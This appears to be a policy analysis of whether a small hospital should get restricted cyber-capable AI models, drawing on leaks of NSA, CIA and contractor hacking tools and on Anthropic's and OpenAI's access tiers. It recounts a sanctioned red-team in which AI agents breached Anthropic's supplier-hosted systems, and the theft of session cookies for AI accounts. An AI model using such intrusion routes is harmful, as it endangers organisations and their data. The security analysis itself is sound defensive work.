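Suppose the model finds 40 weaknesses in the hospital's systems, and one of the two IT staff emails the list to the other. Thirty are in the hospital's own settings, such as a remote login without two-factor authentication. If the list leaks, those thirty endanger only the hospital, and the staff can fix them by correcting the settings. The other ten are flaws in commercial software that hundreds of hospitals use. The staff can't fix those, and a leak would endanger all the other hospitals until the manufacturer writes a patch and everyone installs it.

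A staff member can also leak the list by sending it to the wrong person. Theft is hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. The hospital may learn of the theft only when somebody uses the list in an attack, or may never connect the attack with the list.

Attackers target places that store such information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online tool that chemical plants used to submit vulnerability assessments and security plans. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the device that provided remote access to the tool. Cybersecurity Dive linked the intrusion to zero-days that attackers were then exploiting widely in products from the software company Ivanti.

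According to CISA's (2024) letter to the affected companies, the intruder installed a webshell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine, and returned to it several times over two days. CISA took the system offline on January 26, the day it spotted the activity. Its investigation found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted the files, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the encryption keys.

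This intrusion was a near miss and shouldn't be counted as a theft of vulnerability assessments. It is still instructive because it happened to the agency that advises the rest of the country on cybersecurity. The letter went to companies that had submitted documents as far back as 2007, so one intrusion put up to 16 years of assessments at risk. Encryption seems to have protected them. A hospital that keeps its findings in a mailbox lacks that protection, because an intruder who can open the mailbox can read them.

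The sensitivity of a list of vulnerabilities depends on whose systems it describes. A US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KIRO 7, that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government computer systems within hours during a test. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit them as quickly. Even so, a foreign intelligence service might prefer that list to an account with access to the model, because the hard work of finding the flaws is already done.

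The hospital's list would add little to what others already hold. Anthropic and the maintainers who receive its reports have thousands of flaws without a known patch. A thief who wants flaws in widely used software would do better to steal from Anthropic or a large maintainer. The hospital's list is more useful to someone who wants to attack that hospital, since it shows which of its machines are vulnerable and how to reach them.

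### Supporting software

A model usually runs inside other software that splits a job into steps, gives the model tools such as a code debugger, and checks its results. Niels Provos, the engineer who used older models to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found, relied on such software. If a developer's version of this software leaked, attackers could combine it with a freely downloadable model and get part of the restricted model's ability without an account.

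The OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a leak of Anthropic's source code. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, reports that people copied the code of the company's coding agent across GitHub within hours. It also warns that attackers could study the code to learn how to trick such agents into running hidden commands. By then, takedown requests could not have removed every copy.

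The hospital would rarely hold anything like this, because it would open a finished product in a browser or receive alerts from one. A large software maker, or a company that runs security for many clients (a managed security provider), is more likely to build its own software around the model, and that software would be worth stealing.

### Misuse by an insider

An insider can misuse the capability without having to steal it first. A hospital technician could test a competitor's systems, sell a list of flaws, or lend the login to a friend, as the contractor in the Mythos case reportedly did. Much of this would look to the developer like the work the hospital signed up to do.

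Small teams find insider misuse harder to catch. In a large company, one person can use the model while another reviews the logs. At the hospital, the person who reviews the logs may be the one misusing the account or that person's only colleague.

But a small team also has fewer people who could leak or misuse the model. In an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the security chief David Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the first partner companies had access to Mythos, and he considered a leak almost inevitable for that reason. If 2,000 people across 40 companies had access, the average partner would have 50 users, compared with the hospital's two. Each of the hospital's users would have to be 25 times as likely to misuse the model for the hospital's insider risk to equal the average partner's. That seems unlikely for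 deliberate misuse but more plausible for carelessness.

Lindner went further and concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence beyond the forum's success.

### Leaks from the developer

A developer that refuses to share an AI capability with any hospital can still leak it through its own systems. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Cathedral was taking part in a program that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. Its agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales and personnel, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about the company's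 advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

The 12 hours reported in headlines cover only the successful phase, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*. Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into the company's own software. The defenses around that software apparently held, and the weak point again belonged to a supplier.

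This time, the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed their fixes. The systems also held business contacts and basic account records for some customers. These records could help a real attacker decide whom to target, particularly if they showed which customers had restricted access, though this is not clear from any of the reports.

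Each side has an interest in its version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government and called the results a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully disclosing what it had done. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He judged the problem significant and common among companies that connect outside applications to their systems, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

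Developers also have insiders. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions the October arrest of a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty.

### How much risk one more recipient adds

Lindner is right that every new member of the "elite group" makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 well-secured recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking access during the head start, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39.5%.

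Adding the hospital, which has a 5% chance of leaking, lowers the chance of no leak to 0.605 × 0.95, or about 57.5%, and raises the chance of at least one leak to 42.5%. The hospital is five times as likely to leak as any other recipient, but it adds only three percentage points. With a hundred such hospitals, the chance of at least one leak exceeds 99%.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats all leaks as equally bad. A second leak does further harm because it may give a more dangerous group access to the model than the first did. A leak may also do less harm than the figures imply if the developer notices the stolen account within a day, or if the account can only be used to examine the hospital's own systems. A developer could reasonably admit one hospital as an exception and still refuse to give direct access to every hospital with the same security.

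## What leaked government hacking tools show

Restricted AI models are so new that there is little evidence about how often their recipients leak them. Government hacking tools have a longer record. Intelligence agencies and their contractors limited these tools to small groups of vetted people, much as developers now do with restricted models, but still lost control of several.

### EternalBlue

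The US National Security Agency (NSA) had EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows software for sharing files over a network. It let an attacker take over a vulnerable machine remotely without anyone clicking on anything. According to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), the agency used the exploit for more than five years while it debated whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. SC Magazine reports that some NSA staff wanted to tell the company.

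The public still does not know how the exploit leaked. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) gives a presumed theft date of 2012 or 2013, based partly on timestamps in the documents. If that is right, somebody had the tools for about three years before the public heard of them. The NSA did not tell Microsoft about the flaw until early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch in March. On April 14, the Shadow Brokers published a large bundle of tools that included EternalBlue (CERT-EU, 2019).

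Attackers needed only four weeks to turn the NSA's EternalBlue exploit into a worldwide attack. Gillmor and Honeywell (2017), in *US Government Malware Policy Puts Everyone At Risk*, explain why this was easy. An exploit gets an attacker into a machine, and a separate payload carries out the attack there. The attackers kept the NSA's exploit and replaced its payload with one that encrypts files for ransom. The result, WannaCry, began spreading on May 12, 2017. A second attack using EternalBlue, NotPetya, followed on June 27. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that both caused billions of dollars in damage.

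WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, but WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of its 236 trusts, most of which run hospitals, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without an infection, for example because they shut down email as a precaution. The NHS identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been worse, but on the first evening a security researcher triggered an off switch in WannaCry's code that stopped it from locking machines.

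A patch had been available for about two months before the attack. All the infected NHS organizations had Windows machines that lacked it or were too old for normal support. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so staff could have installed the patch. Better firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched machines. The NHS's central IT body had sent out urgent alerts in March and April, but it had no power to make anyone act on them. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

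People still disagree about how much of this was the NSA's fault. Gillmor and Honeywell, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, blamed the agency for putting its own hacking ahead of everyone else's security. White House adviser Tom Bossert called the United States "extremely careful" in handling such flaws, but did not confirm that the NSA was involved (Fortune, 2017).

Schneier counted five serious Windows zero-days among the leaked tools. Four stayed unpatched until the NSA told Microsoft about them, apparently because nobody else had found and reported them. Secrecy therefore worked for years, as the agency had hoped, but it also meant that the theft gave attackers vulnerabilities they probably would not have found themselves. The NSA warned Microsoft late, but before the tools were released. Without that warning, no machines would have been patched when WannaCry spread.

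### Buckeye's use of NSA tools before the leak

At least one foreign group used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. In its investigation *Buckeye*, the security company Symantec identified the group as Buckeye, which CERT-EU describes as Chinese. The tools came from the Equation Group, the industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA.

Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the NSA's tools. Its evidence best fits the explanation that the NSA used the tools on a network Buckeye could observe, and Buckeye rebuilt them from the recorded traffic. Symantec considers a break-in at a badly secured NSA server, or help from an insider, less likely. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of those tools.

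Buckeye's first known use of the tools was on March 31, 2016, more than a year before their public release, when it attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec later found the same tools in attacks in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Buckeye probably aimed to steal information, and nobody has quantified the damage.

The attacks relied on two zero-days, vulnerabilities that had no fix when the attacks began. Microsoft patched one in March 2017. Symantec found and reported the other, which Microsoft patched in March 2019, almost three years after the first attack. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

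If Symantec's favored explanation is right, the NSA lost these tools by using them. A spy agency has to send its exploits to other people's machines, where somebody may record them. A hospital testing its own network would lose exploits this way only if an intruder was already watching that network, which is possible if the hospital doesn't monitor it.

### Vault 7

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built tools to hack phones and turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. Joshua Schulte, one of its programmers, stole them. The US Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he did it.

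In March 2016 the CIA moved Schulte to another branch after disputes with a colleague. In April he gave himself back administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. His managers noticed, warned him, and took administrator rights away from all the developers. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. On April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used that session to restore his rights, copy the unit's entire archive of tools from the backups, and delete hundreds of log files. He then sent the archive to WikiLeaks.

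WikiLeaks began publishing the material, which it called Vault 7, on March 7, 2017. The files had been stolen ten and a half months earlier, and the CIA had not noticed. In an internal review, the agency admitted that it might still not have known about the theft if a hostile state had taken the files and kept quiet, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office.

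The review found basic security failings. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reports that employees shared administrator passwords, that nothing limited the use of thumb drives, and that the unit had not divided its network to keep its tools apart. Krebs on Security (2020) adds that old data stayed available to all users indefinitely and that no single person was responsible for keeping the systems secure. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency's Security as "Woefully Lax"* reports that nobody was monitoring what users did, so the CIA could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 32 terabytes.

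The Justice Department said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, endangered the CIA's staff and damaged its ability to spy. The judge who sentenced Schulte thought the full extent of the damage would probably never be known, but had "no doubt it was massive" (Fortune, 2024). A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in 2022, and in February 2024 the judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covers crimes involving child sexual abuse images.

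In the official account, the CIA suffered most of the harm, whereas EternalBlue harmed the public. This may be partly because some of the CIA's tools needed a person with access to the target's network, which made them much less useful to a ransomware gang than an exploit that works from anywhere.

The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach* reports that the CIA unit whose hacking tools leaked had neglected to prepare "mitigation packages", protections it could release if the tools got out. Phone makers presumably had to work out what to fix from the documents WikiLeaks published.

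### Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and writes exploits for the US government and some of its allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole from it for three years. Lawfare notes that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he was the kind of person a vetting process would approve.

Between 2022 and 2025 Williams took eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts under which the broker paid him for the components and then periodically for further support. On the day of the sentencing in February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian broker called Operation Zero. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen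 and sold US cyber* (2026) reports that the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury also sanctioned a man who allegedly worked with the firm and is a suspected member of the ransomware group Trickbot, so the tools may have been within reach of ordinary criminals.

The public doesn't know how soon anyone used the tools or against whom. Williams admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million. A prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, which describes their potential reach rather than a known attack. Lawfare points out that the Justice Department has not said which exploits Williams sold. So owners of the affected devices can't tell whether a patch exists.

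### Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits arranged in five chains. Each chain gives an attacker control of a phone when its user visits a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three sets of users in 2025.

It is uncertain who first held Coruna. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026), from a company that sells phone security, concludes that a state almost certainly built the kit and that the state was very likely the United States. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the code and found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of an exploit from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign Kaspersky had discovered on its own office network. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, passes on a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna.

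Schneier thinks Williams probably sold Coruna, but so far this is an inference. The dates fit, since the kit's code checks for a version of iPhone software from December 2023, in the middle of the thefts. However, the Justice Department has not named Coruna, and Google calls the kit's route from one group to the next "unclear".

Google saw the kit spread quickly during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against chosen targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using it on many fake financial sites to attack any vulnerable iPhone that visited and steal cryptocurrency and banking details. Underhill (2026), in *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*, puts the number of compromised phones in the thousands.

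On January 22, 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit, Apple patched the newest of the browser flaws that the kit used to get into phones. The patch was nearly two years old by the time the Chinese criminals were using the kit. But someone had exploited that flaw before Apple fixed it, so earlier owners of the kit may have been able to attack fully updated phones.

The kit was still useful to its new owners after the flaws it exploited were patched. Google warns that several groups have learned advanced techniques from it and can combine them with newly found flaws. Two weeks later, Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second set of iPhone exploits, which surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had been using since at least November 2025. iVerify estimates that about half a dozen such kits are for sale second-hand at any time.

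### FireEye's warning in 2020

The American security company FireEye also lost hacking tools, which it used to test its clients' defenses. In December 2020 it announced that hackers it believed to be working for a state had stolen them. The hackers had got in through a tampered update to software from another company, SolarWinds.

Along with the announcement, FireEye published more than 300 detection rules, which are patterns that security software can use to recognize a particular tool. It also listed the flaws that the tools exploited so that others could patch those first. None of these flaws was a zero-day. FireEye said it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools.

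The CIA had nothing similar ready when WikiLeaks began publishing. But FireEye had an easier task than either agency, because its tools relied on flaws that were already public. If the NSA had published a rule for recognizing EternalBlue in 2016, the rule could have revealed the flaw before Microsoft had a patch. The NSA could still have told Microsoft about the flaw privately in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers first appeared, and given everyone several more months to patch.

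Detection rules help only organizations that run software able to use them. Few hospitals with two IT staff would have downloaded FireEye's rules and installed them by hand, so they would mostly have depended on a supplier whose product updates itself.

### Rich and expert holders still lost their tools

Hacking tools leaked from the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant, which all had far more money and expertise than a rural hospital. One could conclude that how mature an organization's security is makes little difference to the risk of a leak, and therefore that the hospital's poor security is no reason to refuse it AI capabilities.

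The leaks don't show whether agencies protect hacking tools better or worse than rural hospitals would, because rural hospitals have not had stockpiles of exploits to lose. Outsiders also don't know how many tools the agencies kept safe, and news coverage can make an agency that lost one tool in a hundred look as careless as one that lost half.

The Vault 7 review supports the narrower conclusion that an organization can have a large budget, expert staff and terrible operational security. The review found shared passwords, missing logs and unrestricted thumb drives, the same problems a developer would worry about at the hospital. A developer choosing recipients should therefore check such practices directly rather than infer them from an organization's size or reputation.

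Better security practices would not have prevented every leak. The CIA caught Schulte misusing his access rights and revoked them but missed the session he had left open, and Williams ran the company he stole from.

The holders were also slow to discover their losses, or depended on outsiders to reveal them.

| Case | How the tool got out | Time before the loss came to light | Fix available when outsiders were first seen using it? |
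|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Unknown | About three years, if the presumed theft date is right | Yes, for about two months |
| Buckeye | Probably rebuilt from recorded traffic | About three years after first known use | No |
| Vault 7 | Insider | Ten and a half months | Not clear from the public record |
| Trenchant | Insider | Up to three years | Not public |
| Coruna | Unknown, possibly an insider | Unknown | Yes, for 13 months |
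| FireEye | Intrusion through a supplier's software | FireEye announced the theft before anyone published the tools | Yes, though no use was known |

These times probably understate the problem, because the table can't include thefts that nobody discovered. A thief who publishes a tool causes sudden, visible damage but also alerts everyone who needs to patch, while one who sells it quietly gives no such warning. So if a developer has heard of no leak from a recipient, that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

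### Most known victims had not patched

The infected NHS organizations and the owners of the hacked iPhones had not installed fixes that were already available. So the people who suffered most from the agencies' failures were often those with the weakest security, who had never held the tools. A hospital that refuses or never requests a restricted model can still be harmed if someone else leaks it.

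The pattern has exceptions. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to spread to others on the same network, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones. Some trusts that escaped WannaCry still had to use pen and paper because they had shut down their own systems. Patching could not have protected Buckeye's first victims because Microsoft did not yet know about the flaws.

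Investigators also see a somewhat biased sample of attacks. Careful spies use zero-days on a few valuable targets and try to avoid detection, while criminals use old exploits indiscriminately, which produces many victims and a lot of evidence. Known victims are therefore probably less well patched than victims as a whole.

Even so, the NHS knew about the patch, had it for free, and had about eight weeks to install it before WannaCry. A model able to find unknown flaws would have added nothing to that warning. Staff with the time and authority to install the patch or change the firewall settings would have prevented most of the harm.

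### How far an AI model resembles an exploit

Because EternalBlue was a file, the NSA could not see who used it or take it back once the Shadow Brokers had published it, and every copy worked as well as the original. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its users and cut them off. Anthropic ended the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview within about three weeks, but Symantec found that the exploit tool and backdoor Buckeye had used were still appearing in attacks in September 2018, two and a half years after the first attack with them.

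One of the CIA's worst failings was that it had few records of what its users did, and Schulte deleted hundreds of the log files that did exist. Hosting also reduces this problem, because the developer keeps its own records unless the hospital has asked it not to, and a dishonest technician at the hospital could not delete them. The hospital's own poor record-keeping therefore matters less for a hosted model than for a folder of exploits.

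To cut off a thief, a developer has to end every open session as well as change the password. Schulte got around the CIA's response through a session that was already open, and criminals have used a similar weakness against AI accounts. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *The cleanup code is the attack surface*, reports that Anthropic warned some users that thieves were copying the browser sessions that keep people logged in to Claude. A thief with a copied session doesn't need the password or the second login step.

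In another respect, a model is worse than an exploit, because it can look for a new flaw after each patch. EternalBlue attacked one flaw, and Microsoft's patch protected every computer that received it. Anthropic engineers without security training got working exploits from Mythos overnight. At one exploit a night, a thief with three weeks of access would have about 20, close to the number in Coruna. That estimate is generous, because iPhone exploits like Coruna's are among the hardest to write and each request is another chance to get caught.

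If the developer has a 10% chance of catching the thief on any given night, the thief has a 90% chance of getting away with the first exploit. The chance of lasting 20 nights is only about 12% (0.9^20), so few thieves would collect 20 exploits. The 10% is invented, and a real developer's chances would vary from night to night. Still, the calculation suggests that monitoring is much better at preventing a large stockpile than a single theft, and WannaCry needed only one good exploit.

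Anything the thief has already obtained is a file like EternalBlue, as is the hospital's list of unfixed flaws in commercial software. The only remedy for such files is a patch that people actually install.

The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article, gives a different reason for treating past leaks as a poor guide. It argues that they were single shocks that governments absorbed over a decade, whereas AI will keep producing new exploits faster than defenders can respond. It expects county water utilities and regional hospitals to stay unpatched for years. The point about continuous production is sound, but the old leaks were less of a single shock than the article suggests. Coruna's users kept techniques they can apply to new flaws, and a market in second-hand exploits existed before any of this year's models. The article is also mainly about what happens once such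 models are common, when a leak through one hospital would matter less.

The comparison also leaves out what the hospital would gain. EternalBlue could not have patched NHS computers, so hospitals lost nothing by not having it. A model can write exploits, but it can also check a hospital's settings and draft fixes, so a hospital that is refused access loses that help.

The hospital also has different motives from the NSA, which kept quiet about the Windows flaw for years so it could keep using it. The hospital wants its flaws fixed as soon as possible. But a stockpile can still build up when software makers can't fix flaws as fast as they are reported. Anthropic's list of reported flaws without a known patch is closer to the Shadow Brokers' collection than anything in the hospital's mailbox is, and hospitals running the affected software would be among those at risk if the list leaked.

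The comparison with a stolen exploit holds almost completely for a model's weights, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy. Microsoft could at least patch the flaw behind EternalBlue, but no patch would disable a stolen model. Only the developer holds the weights, so the CIA's experience with shared passwords, missing logs and trusted insiders is a more direct warning to AI developers than to the hospitals applying for access.

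## Assessing an applicant: criteria for tiered access

A developer that has secured its own systems still has to decide which applicants to trust with an account. Under the differential access framework, the developer measures what the model can do, chooses a goal, and only then compares applicants. The comparison depends heavily on the goal. The rural hospital is an obvious candidate if the developer wants to keep emergency rooms open, but it has little to offer if the developer wants to fix widely used code.

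### Four baseline tests

Under the framework, an applicant for advanced capabilities should have at least moderately mature security and no history of malicious behavior. It should have no major regulatory violations and be able to prove that it follows existing security standards. It also needs a way to oversee how its staff use the model and to respond to threats, and it should have a record of resolving security incidents.

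The hospital has two IT staff, so nobody independent can oversee its use of the model. It may have no record of resolving incidents, either because none occurred or because staff didn't notice them. The tests have no numerical thresholds, so the developer has to decide what "moderately mature" means for an organization this small.

### Measuring maturity and criticality

The developer then compares the applicants that pass, using further measures.

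| Measure | Evidence a developer can ask for |
|---|---|
| **Maturity** | |
| Skill with AI | Staff who know AI; past use of AI security tools |
| Security and trustworthiness | Incident history, outside audits, security certificates, references from peers |
| Governance | Written rules for using AI, and signs that staff follow them |
| Legal constraints | Which privacy or health-data laws apply, and the record of compliance |
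| Information sharing | Membership in a group that exchanges warnings about threats |
| Location and suppliers | Ownership, countries of operation, outside suppliers |
| **Criticality** | |
| Economic weight | Market share and number of business customers |
| Reach | Number of users and countries served |
| Dependence | How many businesses, governments and critical industries rely on it for security-sensitive work |
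| Downstream effects | Which other organizations an attack on it would expose |

Some of this evidence favors the hospital. It faces penalties under health-data law for carelessness, which gives it a reason to handle the model properly, and it can join an information-sharing group at little cost. It scores worse on the criticality measures, because market share and user numbers mostly favor technology companies such as Microsoft, which has more than 1.4 billion active devices.

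Keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors share first priority. "Force multipliers" come next. These are capable people and organizations that are not critical themselves but improve everyone's security, such as independent researchers who report flaws. They are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

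The framework also has a sample set of tiers.

| Tier | Who gets it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keystone defenders | Use the full model with minimal safeguards, even to automate clearly malicious operations |
| 2 | Smaller infrastructure security companies, startups, managed security providers, researchers | Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not plan a detailed attack on a chosen target |
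| 3 | Everyone else | Use the ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use work |

### First in line but below the baseline

The hospital has first priority as a low-maturity critical actor, but the framework strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organizations that meet the baseline. The sample tiers place the hospital in tier 3 with the general public, so it could be denied those capabilities despite its priority.

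Part of the contradiction arises because "maturity" covers both security and the ability to adopt AI tools. A water company might guard its accounts well but have nobody who knows how to use the model. The developer could admit the company and send someone to help. But the baseline also includes some ability to adopt the tools, and organizations that lack one often lack the other. At the hospital, the people who would have to learn the model are the same people who should be closing old accounts.

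The framework's main answer is to consider the operators' suppliers for access instead of the operators themselves. In the power industry, these suppliers include the makers of control equipment, the developers of industrial security software, the firms that install it, the managed security providers that monitor networks, and penetration testers. Many of them could meet the baseline, and each protects many operators.

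This solves the developer's problem, since the developer never has to lower the baseline, but it does less for the operators. A utility that pays nobody to monitor its network gains nothing when monitoring companies get better tools. It does get better equipment and patches, but it has to install them and correct its own settings. Suppliers also concentrate risk. The tampered SolarWinds update that let hackers into FireEye reached about 18,000 organizations, so a supplier to hundreds of hospitals should face a stricter assessment than any one of those hospitals.

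Industrial suppliers also had to wait for access. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes an anonymous source saying that the people deciding initial access to Project Glasswing "weren't thinking in those terms". Dragos, a supplier that monitors industrial control systems, later announced that it had joined. Its technology chief wrote that the company would share what it learned with others who protect such systems (Lavender, *Dragos Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*).

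### Anthropic's admission rules

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by how much depends on their code. When it added about 150 organizations in June, it said that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. For most of them, it said an attack could affect 100 million people, but it did not explain how it arrived at that figure. The figure was not a minimum for admission, since it did not apply to every new partner. A water company with 400,000 customers serves 0.4% as many people, and a hospital that writes no software has no codebase to assess.

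Anthropic did not publish the security requirements that new Glasswing members had to meet. In August it called them "strict security control requirements" and said it was expanding Glasswing together with the US government. In October it announced that existing members would move to the top level of its Cyber Verification Program, whose controls are public. It has not said whether all existing members already had those controls.

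Anthropic publishes far more about the verification program.

| Level | Meant for | Security controls the applicant attests to | Other evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | A second login step; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Proof of identity; a description of the security work | Two days |
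| Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and in-house teams, up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | For an in-house team, proof of a security program, evidence of the testers' skill, and confirmation that someone authorizes each test in advance | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | All of the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow | None |

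A phishing-resistant login uses something like a hardware key, which will not work on a fake website. With single sign-on, staff reach every service through one central login, so closing a person's account ends all their access. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

Attesting to a control means stating that you have it. With a two-day target, Anthropic can't inspect many networks, so a careless or dishonest applicant could get Defense Access. However, Anthropic's software enforces part of the rule by keeping the advanced capabilities off in the developer console until the customer's keys meet the requirements. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. From December 15, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

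Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to Defense Access, and running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify anyone for the top level. Anthropic's approach is still more generous than the framework's sample tiers, which would leave the hospital with the ordinary model. The entry conditions are also narrower than the four baseline tests. They protect the account, the main thing a thief could steal from a customer of a hosted model, but don't cover where staff keep the list of flaws or whether anyone has time to fix them.

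### OpenAI's admission rules

OpenAI describes three levels of access in its Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak. Standard users get the general models with the usual safeguards. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, but not on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red, which is only for organizations, reduces refusals further and adds models trained for security work.

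Blue access gives far less help with advanced attacks than Red. OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, the specialized model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. A thief who stole a hospital's Blue login would therefore gain almost no extra help with this kind of attack, which is a good reason to admit weakly secured defenders to Blue. But the hospital would also get little help from Blue with advanced penetration testing.

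Since October 1, individuals have needed a physical hardware key to keep Blue access, and the required account settings disable passwords. For organizations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a process in which a company verifies its business identity and OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks", which the guide does not explain. Red requires single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and by default accepts automated requests only from approved internet addresses. The guide sets no comparable login rule for organizations at the Blue level, so on paper a lone researcher faces a stricter login rule there than a county government does.

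OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It doesn't say how much weight each factor gets or what minimum an applicant must meet. A researcher who reports flaws to software makers does well on the last factor, but a hospital that only protects itself does badly.

Being able to pay for a model may matter as much as being approved to use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, estimate that running Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The intended recipients are water systems, the electric grid, state and local government, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects (Help Net Security,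 *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*). Hospitals are not listed, although a nonprofit hospital might qualify. Applicants are asked what they protect and how the credits would help them find and fix vulnerabilities, but applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model (OpenAI, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

Both companies tell applicants which login controls they need and what each access level allows. Their rules don't include a scoring method or a rejection rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies accept an applicant like the hospital, or why they reject one.

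### Government agencies as applicants

Under the framework, CISA and the NSA are keystone defenders because they protect other people's networks as well as their own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do.

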